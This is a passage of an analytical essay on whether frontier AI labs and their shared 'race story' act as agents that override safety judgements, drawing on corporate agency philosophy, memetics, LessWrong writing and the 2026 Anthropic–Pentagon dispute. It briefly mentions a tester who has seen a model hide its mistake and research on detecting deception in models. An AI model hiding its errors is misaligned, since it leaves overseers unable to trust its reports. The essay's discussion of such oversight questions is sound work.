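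Outside reviewers may not solve this problem. According to the summary of a talk by Shazeda Ahmed at CITP, Princeton University's centre for technology policy, members of the community work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations. An assessor from outside a lab may therefore have read the same forums as the people she assesses. Her agreement with them would then be weaker evidence than agreement from someone who learned about risk in aviation or medicine.

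It's less clear that the field teaches recruits to believe a lab's story. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field's origins to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worried about AI destroying humanity. Yudkowsky now wants to stop the development of more powerful AI. The same training can lead one person to join a lab and another to campaign against it, and it has produced some of the labs' best-informed critics, including Kokotajlo. The 30 per cent in the model could easily be too low for safety teams. Also, most staff at a large lab don't work on safety, and many of them may never have read the field's forums.

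The field's teaching and the labs' rationale are most alike on the race with China. In their summary of *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency*, a podcast episode with Ahmed, the hosts say that the field keeps reproducing its own sense of urgency, much of it rooted in American hostility to China. Amodei's remarks about authoritarian powers fit that description. But that doesn't show whether he is wrong, and after the incidents of 2026 people could feel urgency without learning it from anyone.

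### New wording, old habits

Founding documents alone do not preserve an organisation's story, as the changes to OpenAI's official purpose suggest. As a non-profit, OpenAI has to state its mission in its US tax returns, and it has repeatedly rewritten the statement. In its 2016 return, it said it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities". That promise was gone by the 2018 return. A later version said OpenAI aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its 2024 return, OpenAI dropped the word "safely" and the phrase about money, leaving the aim of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

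OpenAI's new mission sentence, which dropped "safely", closely matched one in its 2018 charter. Critics took the change as a sign that the company cared less about safety, and they may be right. But OpenAI had been using two versions of its mission for years, and few employees are likely to have consulted the one on the tax form. Changes in such documents are better evidence of what lawyers and executives were willing to sign than of how staff made decisions.

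OpenAI's working habits seem to have changed more slowly than its stated mission. In testimony to Congress in 2023, Altman defended the gradual release of OpenAI's tools. More than three years later, after the company had lost the leaders of its Superalignment team and rewritten its mission, Robinson still described an organisation that expected to solve problems as they arose. NASA showed the same gap between wording and practice when it stopped calling the shuttle operational but kept scheduling it as if it were.

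Habits can also change quickly when managers want them to. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed thought that its norms on talking to outsiders were shifting. Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause while the chief executive who had adopted it was still in charge. In both cases the old rule had begun to work against the company's interests. Releasing models in steps lets a lab launch sooner, so its leaders have had much less reason to abandon that practice.

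## Is an AI lab an agent over and above its members?

OpenAI went on releasing models in stages after several of its leading safety researchers had left. When a company keeps behaving the same way after people leave, journalists often say that the company itself wants something. Some philosophers think such statements can be literally true, while others take them as shorthand for what individuals do. If a lab does have aims of its own, replacing one reckless executive may change very little, and we may have reason to blame the lab as well as the people in it.

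### How a company can have its own reasons

The philosopher Peter French argued in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979) that companies act intentionally. He based this on their "corporate internal decision structure", which consists of an organisation chart showing who may decide what and a set of rules for which decisions count as the company's. The rules depend partly on procedure (whether the right people voted) and partly on policy (whether the decision fits the company's established aims). In his view, when people follow this structure, their separate acts combine into an act of the company.

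On French's account, a company's reason for acting can differ from the reasons of all its members. Three directors might vote to release a model, one for the bonus, one to please the chief executive and one to end the meeting sooner. The reason recorded in the minutes is that the model meets the safety policy. French would count that as the company's reason, even though none of the directors voted for that reason.

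French's test works only if the official structure is the one that matters. In November 2023 OpenAI's board had the authority to dismiss Altman and used it, so by that test OpenAI itself dismissed him. He was back five days later because employees and Microsoft had power that the official structure didn't give them. French could say that OpenAI changed its mind, but knowing the official structure wouldn't have helped anyone predict the reversal.

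French also drew a conclusion that goes beyond his argument. *Corporate Moral Agency*, a set of university lecture notes, quotes his view that we should treat corporations as "full-fledged moral persons", with the rights and duties that moral persons normally have. Patricia Werhane, another philosopher, replied with an imaginary company called Robotron, run entirely by robots and computers. Robotron would have a decision structure and could act intentionally, but that wouldn't be enough to make it a moral person.

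### Three conditions for a group agent

In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit start from a simpler idea of an agent, as something that has representations of how things are, motivations about how they should be, and the capacity to act on both. According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), they treat these three conditions as necessary and jointly sufficient, so an agent doesn't have to be conscious. Their example is a small robot that moves about a table and sets fallen cylinders upright. Pettit explains in later work that such a robot has to register differences between scenes and adjust its behaviour to match. A robot that made the same movements wherever the cylinders lay wouldn't be an agent.

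A lab seems to qualify as an agent. Its evaluation reports represent what a model can do, its mission and revenue plans state its goals, and it can act on both by training, releasing or withdrawing a model. But if its plans stayed the same whatever the reports showed, the reports would not be working as representations. The lab might still be an agent, but one that acted on other information, such as sales figures.

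Many things pass this test, so List and Pettit also have to show that a group's attitudes are more than the sum of its members' attitudes. They use the discursive dilemma, in which voting on the reasons for a conclusion can give a different result from voting on the conclusion itself. For example, two panels of three reviewers might each assess whether a model meets three conditions for release. On the first panel, each reviewer doubts a different condition. On the second, all three doubt only the safeguards. All six reviewers think that the lab shouldn't release the model. But if the lab decides by majority vote on each condition, the first panel approves the release and the second refuses it.

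All three members of each panel answer "no" on the release, yet one panel's collective answer is "yes" and the other's is "no". The group's view of the release therefore can't be a function of the members' views of the release alone. To work out what the group will decide, we also need to know what the members think about the other questions and how the lab combines their answers.

This does not make the group mysterious, because its members' attitudes and the way they are organised together determine its attitudes. List and Pettit claim only that the group's attitude on an issue depends on its members' attitudes across all the issues, not just on that one.

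They also distinguish a group like this from one that has authorised somebody to speak for it, as Thomas Hobbes's subjects authorise their sovereign. Pettit calls belief in that kind of group agent "redundant", because anything we could say about the group we could say about its spokesman. An AI lab can come close to being such a group. OpenAI's framework gives the chief executive the final decision on a release, and if Altman settled every question himself, "OpenAI decided" would mean little more than "Altman decided". In practice he relies on thresholds, tests and summaries that other people designed, some of whom have since left. The more his decisions depend on these, the less redundant it is to talk about OpenAI as an agent.

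### Predicting a lab from its goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a different test, which ignores how the decision gets made. We take the "intentional stance" towards something when we assume that it has beliefs and goals and predict that it will do whatever would serve those goals if the beliefs were true. Dennett counts anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way as an intentional system, in a passage quoted in List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. A volcano fails the test because we predict its eruptions better from pressure and heat than from any beliefs or goals we might assume it has.

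List argues that group agents are real. Economists explain the behaviour of firms by treating them as rational agents, and scholars of international relations do the same with states. List thinks both fields need to treat them this way. He argues that if we have to ascribe a property to something in order to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional reason to believe that it has the property. Physicists believe in electromagnetic fields on similar grounds.

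List doesn't count pedestrians on a street as an agent, nor workers on strike, who act together but whose behaviour we can explain person by person. By his standard, OpenAI is a plausible agent but the AI industry isn't, because the industry has no common process for forming views and acting on them, and nobody decided on its behalf to race.

Someone who knew nothing about OpenAI's employees could have predicted, just from its goal of staying at the frontier, that it would keep training larger models, raise money for chips and replace researchers who left. But knowing that goal would not have helped them predict what happened on the day the board dismissed Altman. So a lab may behave like an agent most of the time but not in a crisis, when its members disagree about who is in charge.

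### Does the lab do anything that people don't?

Kirk Ludwig, in two books published in 2016 and 2017, argues that only individuals act. When two people carry a sofa upstairs, each helps to bring about the same event, and we don't need to count the pair as a third agent. He extends this to institutions through the roles that people accept. When a spokeswoman announces a new model, her words count as OpenAI's announcement because the people concerned have given her that role and recognise it. On this view, "OpenAI released the model" means that various people, in roles that others accepted, did things that together counted as a release.

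A related worry is that the lab's own aims seem to play no causal role if its members' actions fully explain why a model was released. Individual people wrote the code, signed the form and pressed the button.

List and Pettit answer with the example of a sealed flask of boiling water that cracks. A particular molecule broke the glass by striking its weak point, but the temperature is usually the better explanation, because at that temperature one molecule or another was almost bound to break it.

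A release can work in the same way. Suppose a lab wants to launch and takes the release form to one manager after another until somebody signs. If each of five managers would refuse 30 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all five refuse is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 per cent. Who signed therefore explains little about why the lab launched, because if that manager had refused, another would almost certainly have signed.

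Ludwig could accept the arithmetic and point out that somebody has to carry the form from desk to desk. The "lab's aim" would then be the intentions of that person and of whoever gave the instruction. It's hard to see what observation could settle this, since both sides expect the same release on the same day. Whether the aim would survive a change of staff matters more for predicting what labs will do. If new managers would also keep looking for a signature, we can reasonably call the aim the lab's, even if Ludwig is right about what that description ultimately means.

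### Does blaming the lab let its members off?

List and Pettit think we can hold a group responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge its options, and controls which one it takes. They worry that if only individuals could be responsible, a firm could divide its decisions among so many people that nobody did anything bad enough to be blamed. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The official inquiry found carelessness throughout the company, but a manslaughter trial of the company and some of its staff collapsed.

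The panel whose members doubted different conditions is a case of this kind. Each reviewer honestly reported her doubt and did nothing wrong, yet the lab released a model that all three thought unsafe. French and Werhane defended the claim that some of a company's blame can't be passed on to individuals, even in principle. Garrett (1989) called this "unredistributable corporate moral responsibility".

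Blaming the company doesn't excuse its members, because blame isn't a fixed amount to be divided between them. If ten people push a car off a cliff when six could have managed it, each is still to blame, even though the other nine would have been enough. List and Pettit hold that individuals can still be responsible for designing the group's procedures, belonging to it and carrying out its decisions. In the reviewers' case, we should ask who chose to count votes condition by condition, and whether anybody had warned them what could happen.

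The excuse may still quiet people's consciences. Bandura lists spreading responsibility over a group as one way people do this, and "the company is to blame" does it very well. Penalties on a company also fail to single out the people responsible. If California wins its case against OpenAI, the company's owners will bear the cost, including employees with shares who objected to the conduct. An investigation that names only the lab leaves the people who made the decision free to make it again.

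### A model of labs as seekers of power

In 2026 Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk, applied something like Dennett's test to the frontier labs. He models a lab as a seeker of power with a layer of safety habits on top. The layer includes safety staff, research projects, policies, public promises and the lab's story about being responsible. He accepts that all these influence what the lab does, but he expects the lab will always bend or discard any that seriously conflict with its power or its ability to build stronger models.

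Ruthenis allows that employees and their leaders may sincerely believe the story, and he doesn't accuse anyone of lying. He denies that the power-seeking part matches any particular department or group of people. So he can't point to a decision structure, as French could, and his model has to be judged by its predictions.

| What Ruthenis expects | Evidence that fits | Evidence that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
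| A lab funds safety projects only while they are cheap | OpenAI reportedly withheld computing power it had promised to the Superalignment team | No clear case |
| It drops safety policies that get in the way of a highly profitable release | Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause | OpenAI cancelled a release after internal tests |
| Staff adjust their beliefs to fit its decisions, leave or lose their jobs | Leike, Coxon and Robinson resigned | Hundreds of OpenAI employees publicly asked for rules to slow AI down |
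| It supports caution only while caution costs little | Anthropic's six-week postponement may have delayed dangerous capabilities by only a few days | OpenAI says its pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage |

The entries in the right-hand column all date from after Ruthenis published his model, so they are a fairer test of it than events he already knew about. They aren't decisive, because OpenAI may have been protecting itself from lawsuits and regulators, and the only evidence of the disadvantage is OpenAI's own statement.

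A handful of cases also can't establish "every time". If a lab gave way to its commercial interests nine times out of ten, there would still be a 59 per cent chance of it doing so in five cases in a row. But a single clear exception would refute the claim. Ruthenis asked his readers for one, and a reader suggested the OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman as a mild exception, though it worked out for the company in the end.

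Ruthenis's best example, OpenAI's broken promise to its Superalignment team, also has a problem. A commenter replied that breaking the promise was bad for OpenAI even by selfish standards, because the bad publicity outweighed anything it had gained by making it. A clever seeker of power would have promised less, promised nothing or kept its promise. The commenter attributes the reversal to the upheaval on OpenAI's board. If so, OpenAI did break a safety promise, as Ruthenis would expect, but this looks more like the result of a change in who held power there than like one agent pursuing a steady aim.

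### What cheap concessions can buy

The same commenter accepts much of the model but is still fairly hopeful. The commenter thinks labs protect their time more than their resources. The people who build new AI models hate it when a safety review moves their release date. They mind much less if a safety team takes 5 per cent of the computing power, and even less if that team stays out of their way.

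Rough numbers make this plausible. If computing takes up half of a 100-day project, and thinking, writing code and meetings take up the rest, losing 5 per cent of the chips adds less than three days, while a one-month safety review adds a month. Yet 5 per cent of a frontier lab's computing power is far more than safety researchers could hope to get elsewhere. Both sides can gain from the exchange, provided the researchers do useful work with the computing power.

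Another participant objected that this describes a company gaining a good reputation while giving up too little for it. They added that safety work can't stop a bad release if it never delays one. The commenter replied that good research is still good if it also brings the lab favourable press, and that nobody has to say anything untrue to earn that press.

Both views seem right, but about different kinds of safety work. A new method for detecting deception in models could help every lab, and a power-seeking company might willingly pay for it. The tester who has seen a model hide its mistake needs three more weeks before the launch, not more chips, and by the commenter's own account, delay is the concession a lab is least willing to make.

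### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Ruthenis said one current event had made him think somewhat better of a lab. By late 2024, Anthropic's model Claude was available on a platform for secret government work. Scientific American reports that, by public accounts, it was the first large language model inside classified systems. The Pentagon then demanded that AI companies make their models available for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

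In February 2026 President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the government labelled it a supply chain risk. OpenAI stepped in almost at once. The newsletter article *AI vs. the pentagon* reports that Altman said OpenAI would take the contract and keep the same two limits, but that he was willing to let the Pentagon define what counted as lawful.

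Ruthenis expected Anthropic's resistance to fail. He thought the company would probably give in straight away, give in when the government invoked the Defense Production Act (a law for compelling companies to serve national defence), or keep the contract and let its limits erode slowly under pressure. Otherwise he expected the government to destroy it. He also said in advance what would improve his opinion of Anthropic, including the company losing the partnership at great cost but surviving as a frontier lab.

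Two courts have since reached different conclusions about the government's conduct. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her finding that officials acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon, in a separate case under a different legal rule. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but held that the label depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The dissenting judge thought the law wasn't aimed at a contractor that openly enforced its own restrictions.

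The appeals court's decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. It doesn't ban Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review. Hegseth has called the military ban "permanent", according to the forum post *concerning macrostrategic implications of fable 5 export*.

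### Does the outcome count against Ruthenis?

By the end of September, Anthropic had lost the partnership but had not given in, and it was still one of the leading labs. That is close to the result Ruthenis said would change his mind. If Anthropic lost a great deal, the result counts against his model of the company by his own standard.

The contract was worth $200 million, about a quarter of 1 per cent of what Anthropic raised on the stock market in November. But the company couldn't know in February that it would lose so little, and its leaders' motives are better judged by the risk they accepted then than by the eventual loss. *AI vs. the pentagon* describes a threat that reached far beyond the contract, to Nvidia, Google and almost every other large technology company that did business with Anthropic, although the law covers only defence work. If Anthropic's leaders saw a 5 per cent chance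 of losing a company worth even $100 billion, the expected loss was $5 billion, or 25 times the value of the contract.

Refusing may also have won Anthropic the loyalty of staff and customers who dislike military surveillance. One commenter read the refusal as a power play to establish early that the government couldn't dictate how Anthropic trains its models. Another essay, *anthropic has solved alignment*, attributes both the company's push for stronger models and its abandoned pledge to a single objective, on the grounds that "a dead company saves nobody". If giving in would have counted as keeping power and refusing counts as gaining it, the theory predicts nothing. To his credit, Ruthenis avoided this problem by committing to a prediction beforehand.

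The more surprising the outcome was under Ruthenis's model, the more it should lower our confidence in that model. Someone might start out 80 per cent confident in the model, and think Anthropic had a 10 per cent chance of refusing and surviving if the model is right and a 40 per cent chance if it is wrong. The outcome should then lower her confidence to 50 per cent. If she raises the 10 per cent to 25 because refusing might have improved Anthropic's reputation, her confidence should fall only to about 71 per cent.

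A commenter made a less cynical amendment to the model, pointing out that power isn't a single quantity. A military contract and a reputation for independence bring different kinds of influence, and often nobody can say which is greater. When the options can't be ranked, the lab's story about itself can determine which one it chooses. This would explain why OpenAI and Anthropic, which both want to stay at the frontier, made different choices when the Pentagon offered them similar terms.

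The refusal was also narrow. The newsletter Forward Future notes that Amodei said fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical" for national defence, but objected that current models weren't reliable enough to control them. That is a safety judgement in the sense used here, and Anthropic took a serious risk to uphold it. But the refusal restricted what one customer could do with a finished model and didn't slow the development of the next one. In the same month, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when its safeguards fell short.

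Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also backed the judgement. We don't know what the company would have done if he had wanted to accept the Pentagon's terms and a tester had told him the model wasn't reliable enough.

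## Can a shared story itself be an agent?

A lab could be an agent without its story being one. On the ordinary view, a story such as "if we stop, someone less careful will win" is something people at a lab say and believe, and only those people, or perhaps the lab, can act. Some writers think instead that ideas and texts can act through people, so a lab that keeps racing may be serving its story. If they are right, a story could override safety judgements even when nobody at the lab wants it to.

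Biologists, philosophers, sociologists and users of internet forums have all defended something like the idea that a shared story can be an agent. Some say only that texts have effects, while others say that ideas have interests or even minds.

### Ideas that spread for their own benefit

The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) for a unit of culture that people pass on by imitation, such as a tune, a catchphrase or a way of making pots. He argued that memes evolve much as genes do, because the ones that people remember for longer, repeat more often and copy more accurately become common. A meme can therefore spread because it is "advantageous to itself", whether or not it benefits the people who hold it.

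Daniel Dennett compared such ideas to the lancet fluke, a parasite that gets into an ant's brain and makes it climb a blade of grass, where a grazing sheep may swallow it. Being eaten kills the ant but lets the fluke breed inside the sheep. Dennett thought we should ask whether any given ideology helps its believers or only helps itself spread. The psychologist Susan Blackmore went further in *The Meme Machine* (1999), arguing that the self is a bundle of memes. Dawkins had said that people can rebel against their memes, but Blackmore replied that there is no self separate from the memes that could rebel.

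In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit applies this approach to people who build AI. Most of them know the arguments that AI could end in catastrophe but work on it anyway, and they want to think of themselves as good. This conflict is uncomfortable, and ideas that relieve the discomfort tend to spread whether or not they are true. Kulveit focuses mainly on the view that AI should replace humanity, but he also lists "it's better if the good guys develop AGI" among these ideas.

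Kulveit expects the discomfort to be strongest among those closest to building AGI. Finding that they also hold the comforting beliefs most firmly wouldn't show that discomfort was the cause, because they also know more about AI than most people and chose to work on it. The explanation also fits the labs' critics, since someone who has resigned may find it a relief to think that her old employer is reckless. Because Kulveit deliberately ignores whether the ideas are true, we can't use his account to tell a belief that spread because it was comforting from one that spread because people had checked it.

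An idea can spread very well without aiming at anything. In 2003 Charles Bennett, Ming Li and Bin Ma reconstructed the family tree of 33 versions of a chain letter from the changes people had made in copying it. The letter promised good luck to those who passed it on and bad luck to those who didn't. It was a replicator in Dawkins's sense, because people copied it with variations and some versions spread better than others. But it had no plan, so if post offices had started to intercept it, no copy would have changed its wording in response, although a version that happened to get through might have become common. Dawkins likewise used "selfish" as shorthand for statements about which genes become more frequent.

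The anthropologist Dan Sperber doubts that most ideas are even replicators. Suppose each person in a long line glances at a drawing and redraws it from memory for the next person. A meaningless scribble soon changes beyond recognition, but a five-pointed star survives because everyone recognises it and draws the star they already know how to draw, correcting any wobble in the version they saw. Sperber argues that something counts as a copy only if it gets its likeness from the original, and by that standard the later stars aren't copies. He thinks people rebuild most ideas this way, and that similar minds in similar circumstances arrive at similar results, which he calls attractors.

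Like the star, the race story seems to be something people can work out without copying it. A newcomer who is told that several companies are building a dangerous technology, and that hers is the most careful, can work out the rest herself. Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein reasoned similarly in 1939, before AI labs existed, when they warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs because they feared Germany might build one first. But AI researchers know this history well, so some may have copied the argument from the physicists.

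The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd replied to Sperber in 2002 that a population's beliefs can still evolve when individuals copy them badly, provided that they prefer to copy some people over others. If staff listen most to colleagues who win promotion, those colleagues' beliefs will spread even if everybody garbles them slightly. But this explanation depends more on the promoted colleagues and the people who promoted them, and less on the meme's own interests.

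### Decisions that produce decisions

In *Organization and Decision*, published in German in 2000, after his death, the sociologist Niklas Luhmann described an organisation as a system of decisions that produce further decisions. He placed people in the system's environment, outside the system itself. No decision can happen without people, just as no plant can grow without sunlight. But he thought a decision belongs to the organisation because of its link to earlier and later decisions, and that nobody's thoughts are part of that chain.

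A lab's release fits this description. The lab adopts a threshold at one meeting, picks a test for it at another and accepts a score at a third. The chief executive then approves the model without reviewing the evidence behind any of these steps. Luhmann called this "uncertainty absorption", a term he borrowed from the organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon. People pass on a conclusion without the evidence for it, and those who receive it treat it as more certain than its authors did. This is why the chief executive never heard the tester's doubts about her model.

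Luhmann's theory also covers shared stories. An organisation can formally adopt a budget or policy and later repeal it, but its members also rely on premises that nobody decided on, which Luhmann counted as its culture. If the race story is one of these premises, the lab can't repeal it by a vote, because it never came from a decision. Anthropic could replace its scaling policy on a particular day in February 2026, but it couldn't have ended, that same day, its staff's belief that rivals are careless.

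Luhmann's theory has trouble explaining why one decision follows another. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, it made a valid decision, and later decisions should have built on it. Instead, employees and Microsoft treated it as something to reverse. Every later decision still referred to the dismissal, so Luhmann could say the chain of decisions never broke, but that would have been equally true if Altman had stayed away. To explain why Altman came back, we need to know what the employees wanted and feared, which Luhmann treats as part of the organization's environment. His theory is better at showing how a premise can last without anyone defending it than at predicting what a lab will do. He didn't claim that the premise itself was an agent.

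### Texts that act

Some communication scholars say that texts act, but they mean something modest by it. François Cooren argued in *Textual Agency* (2004) that reports, contracts, memos and work orders do things in organisations, and that we can accept this without "some modern form of animism". Cooren, Thompson and colleagues (2006), in *From Agency to Structure*, define agency as the capacity to make a difference. A sign at the entrance to a large building makes a difference because, without it, visitors crowd round the concierge to ask the way. But it does so only if people read it.

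On this view, people and objects share most actions, and speakers choose which of them to mention. Cooren and colleagues point out that a dismissed employee can say that the letter, the director of human resources or the company told her she had lost her job. All three are correct, but each directs her anger at a different target. A lab explaining a release has a similar choice. "The evaluations cleared the model" and "the chief executive approved the model" may both be true, but a lab that mentions only the evaluations leaves out the person who could have refused.

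Timothy Kuhn's 2008 theory of the firm applies this approach to something much closer to a shared story. According to *The Communicative Constitution of Organization, Organizing, and Organizationality* (Schoeneborn, Kuhn and Kärreman, 2019), Kuhn thinks an "authoritative text" holds a company together. This text is an account of what the company is, where it is heading, who has authority and what conduct is appropriate, and it needn't be a single document. It is never finished, because people inside and outside the company struggle over its meaning. But it can become an actor in its own right by guiding what people say and do at work. OpenAI's mission, which both sides cited in the crisis over Altman, is a plausible example.

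The best objection is that making a difference isn't enough for agency. Schoeneborn and colleagues describe a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that gave the wrong figure for how much of the Netherlands lies below sea level. After an outcry, the Dutch government created a blog where climate scientists and sceptics could debate. The wrong figure made a difference, so it had agency in Cooren's sense, but it wasn't trying to start a debate. Similarly, if builders brick up the main entrance, the sign will keep directing visitors there until somebody changes it.

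Cooren and colleagues could accept all this, because they say they aren't claiming that objects have souls. The dispute is then mostly about the word "agent". But their definition is too broad for us to identify what overrode a safety judgement. The release form, the launch calendar and the tester's own report would all count as agents alongside the story, because each made a difference.

### Egregores

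The boldest version of this idea comes from online forums about reasoning and AI risk. *Egregores*, a reference page on LessWrong, the best known of these forums, takes its title from a word in Western esotericism for a spirit that arises from a group's thoughts. On the forum, the word means a collective that seems to act like a being, often against its members' interests. The page describes egregores as programs that run on groups of people and tend to keep themselves going. It says it's unclear whether they have minds, but adds that a human mind is itself a collective of neurons.

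This definition covers two different things. Microsoft is an egregore because of how its people are organised, so the case for calling it an agent is the same as for any other company. But LessWrong also counts "Moloch", a name for all failures of coordination, which has no members or procedures. The name comes from Scott Alexander's 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch", which imagines a demon behind arms races and other traps that everyone hates but cannot leave. Alexander used the demon to show how little such a system resembles an agent, since nobody steers it.

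In "We're already in AI takeoff" (2022), the LessWrong user Valentine took the idea much more literally. Valentine argued that superhuman intelligences already exist as clusters of ideas that preserve themselves, cloud people's thinking and keep them from cooperating. On this account, people who try to make AI safe without first freeing themselves from these clusters may end up serving them. Valentine said these creatures live both in individual believers and in exchanges between people, including exchanges with opponents, who spread a slogan by attacking it.

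One reader objected that ideas change too much in retelling to evolve anything so sophisticated. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out the general condition in 1971: a version of anything that copies itself dies out unless each instance leaves, on average, at least one accurate copy. Suppose that an argument has 20 steps and that each step survives a retelling 90 per cent of the time. The chance that the whole argument survives is

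0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

so each person who knows it would have to teach it to more than eight others to keep the accurate version alive. A slogan with a single step would need just over one. This kind of evolution should therefore be good at producing slogans and bad at producing elaborate strategies. Writing helps, because a document can carry all 20 steps without error, but by Sperber's argument each reader still has to rebuild them.

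Valentine replied that evolving ideas had produced civilisation, the Crusades and the Nazis. Ideas mattered to all of these, but so did popes, kings and party officials, who could plan. Valentine also conceded that harmful egregores have very little foresight and will be as surprised as everyone else when AGI arrives. It's hard to see why we should call something a superintelligence if it can't anticipate the main result of its own activity.

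A commenter on Ruthenis's post about power-seeking labs made a narrower claim, that AI builders are drawn in by a particular set of arguments. These arguments hold that superintelligence is inevitable and more important than anything else, and that whoever solves intelligence can use it to solve every other problem. Someone who accepts them and then becomes frightened of AI will try to solve that problem the same way, by starting a lab to save the world from the other labs. The commenter thinks this explains why Anthropic could rewrite its safety policy but not stop racing.

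There is a real pattern behind this. In May 2015, months before he and Elon Musk founded OpenAI with others, Altman emailed Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Anthropic's founders later started their own lab to make AI less risky. But an argument can persuade people because it is good, and many people who accept its premises about the power of AI, such as Yudkowsky, conclude that everyone should stop. The commenter calls the package an "attractor", a word Sperber also uses, but an attractor doesn't have to be an agent any more than a valley where rain collects does.

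### Testing the race story

We can test the race story more strictly, using roughly the conditions that List and Pettit set for group agents and Dennett's requirement that treating something as an agent should help us predict its behaviour.

The story "if we stop, a less careful lab wins" represents the world, but like a printed weather forecast, it has no expectations of its own. List and Pettit's robot, by contrast, adjusts its movements to where the cylinders are. When a careless rival goes bankrupt, the story stays the same, and only the people who use it can notice that the rival is gone.

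It's also unclear what the story's goal would be. It might be to keep the lab racing or to get people to repeat the story, and these can conflict. In the autumn of 2026 Amodei restated much of the case for staying ahead of authoritarian states while arguing for a slower pace. His essays helped to spread the story but weakened its influence on what labs do. If the story were an agent, we couldn't tell from the story whether this was a success or a setback for it.

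It is harder to say whether the story acts, because labs also act only through people. But a lab, unlike the story, has staff with assigned duties and someone with the authority to redirect them, so if one manager refuses to sign a release form, the lab can take it to another. If a researcher stops believing the race story, her colleagues may argue with her, but the story can't assign anyone to do it. The story acts in Cooren's sense, because it makes a difference, but it has no way to choose between actions.

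The Manhattan Project is a useful comparison for whether a shared story can correct itself. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared a German bomb. By late 1944 it was becoming clear that Germany wasn't close to having one, so the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project. Almost all his colleagues stayed, and by 1945 they had other reasons for continuing, including the war with Japan. The original story didn't correct itself; individual scientists changed their plans or their reasons for continuing.

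Someone who believes in egregores could reply that a brain corrects itself even though no single neuron does. But neurons are connected so that new evidence can change what the whole brain does. If a story's believers were connected like that, with ways to gather evidence and settle on a shared view, they would be a group agent, and we could explain their behaviour without assuming the story has a mind of its own.

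The remaining test is whether treating the story as an agent improves our predictions. Suppose we try to predict 20 of a lab's decisions. We get 14 right if we know everybody's incentives, and 17 if we also know who believes the race story. The three extra successes would show that the story matters, since people act on it, but not that it is an agent. To show that, we would have to do better still by assuming that the story has aims of its own, and nobody has made such a comparison at an AI lab.

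The most promising prediction of that kind is that the story will find a new rival whenever it loses an old one. Altman worried about Google in 2015, and in 2026 both Amodei and Lifland worried about China. A story that wanted to survive would change rivals like this, but so would people looking for a reason to keep building AI, and so would honest people in an industry where new rivals really do keep appearing. The story also helps make itself true, because each lab that races gives the others a reason to race. A rumour that a bank is about to fail does the same when it prompts customers to withdraw their money, and we can explain that without treating the rumour as an agent.

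The race story therefore fails the test for agency. It has content and effects, but the abilities an agent needs belong to the people who use the story or to the organisations they work for.

### What each label would change

The label matters to anyone who wants to alter a lab's course, because each suggests a different remedy.

| If the race story is… | What happens at the lab | What might change the lab's course |
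|---|---|---|
| an agent | The story adjusts its methods to keep the lab racing | Opposing it as one would an adversary, and expecting it to respond |
| a replicator | Staff pass on the versions that spread best, true or not | Changing what recruits hear and whom the lab promotes, or offering a rival story that spreads as well |
| a tool | Leaders or staff use the story to get what they already want | Changing what they want or can gain; refuting the story only sends them to look for another |
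| a mere pattern | People in the same position keep reaching the same conclusion | Changing the position, for example through an agreement that lets labs verify each other's restraint |

All these labels except the first can be right at once. A chief executive may use the story as a tool in a release meeting, while a recruit learns it from him and a researcher at another lab works it out alone. We can tell the labels apart by what makes the story fade. If people use it as a tool, they should cite rivals when they want to launch and ignore them when they are inconvenient. If it is a replicator, it should weaken in teams where nobody teaches it. If it is a pattern, convenience and teaching will make little difference while the race continues.

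The example of the atomic scientists, and the ease with which a newcomer can reconstruct the argument, suggest that the pattern explains much of the story's persistence. That is a reason to prefer remedies like the common limits Amodei has proposed to better onboarding, because onboarding would only make the story less familiar, while common limits would make it less true. A pattern can also be a correct response to the facts. If a careless rival really would take over, people will keep saying so however well a lab guards against slogans.

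Calling the story an agent creates its own problems. It gives people at the lab another way to spread the blame, onto something that no court or board can question. It also makes honest argument harder. If a researcher defends racing and her critics reply that an egregore has possessed her, they haven't answered her argument, and anything more she says will seem to confirm their claim.

A lab could test whether it is teaching the story by asking recruits from outside the field, on their first day and again six months later, what would happen if the lab paused for a year. If most of them gave the race argument on the first day, the lab can't have taught it to them, though they might have read it in a newspaper. If they gave it only after six months, they had either picked it up from colleagues or learned more about the competition. To tell these apart, the lab could ask which rival they had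 in mind and what they knew about its safeguards.

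## When does a researcher's objection change the decision?

A lab can change a decision without changing its story. Google gave up a military contract in 2018 after its staff protested. In 2026 OpenAI twice paused training on its most capable models, then shelved a model it had planned to release. These cases can help the tester only if we know whether insiders' judgement, outside pressure or an accident changed the decision. She is trying to prevent an accident, so a lab that listens only after one would be no use to her.

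### Google and Project Maven

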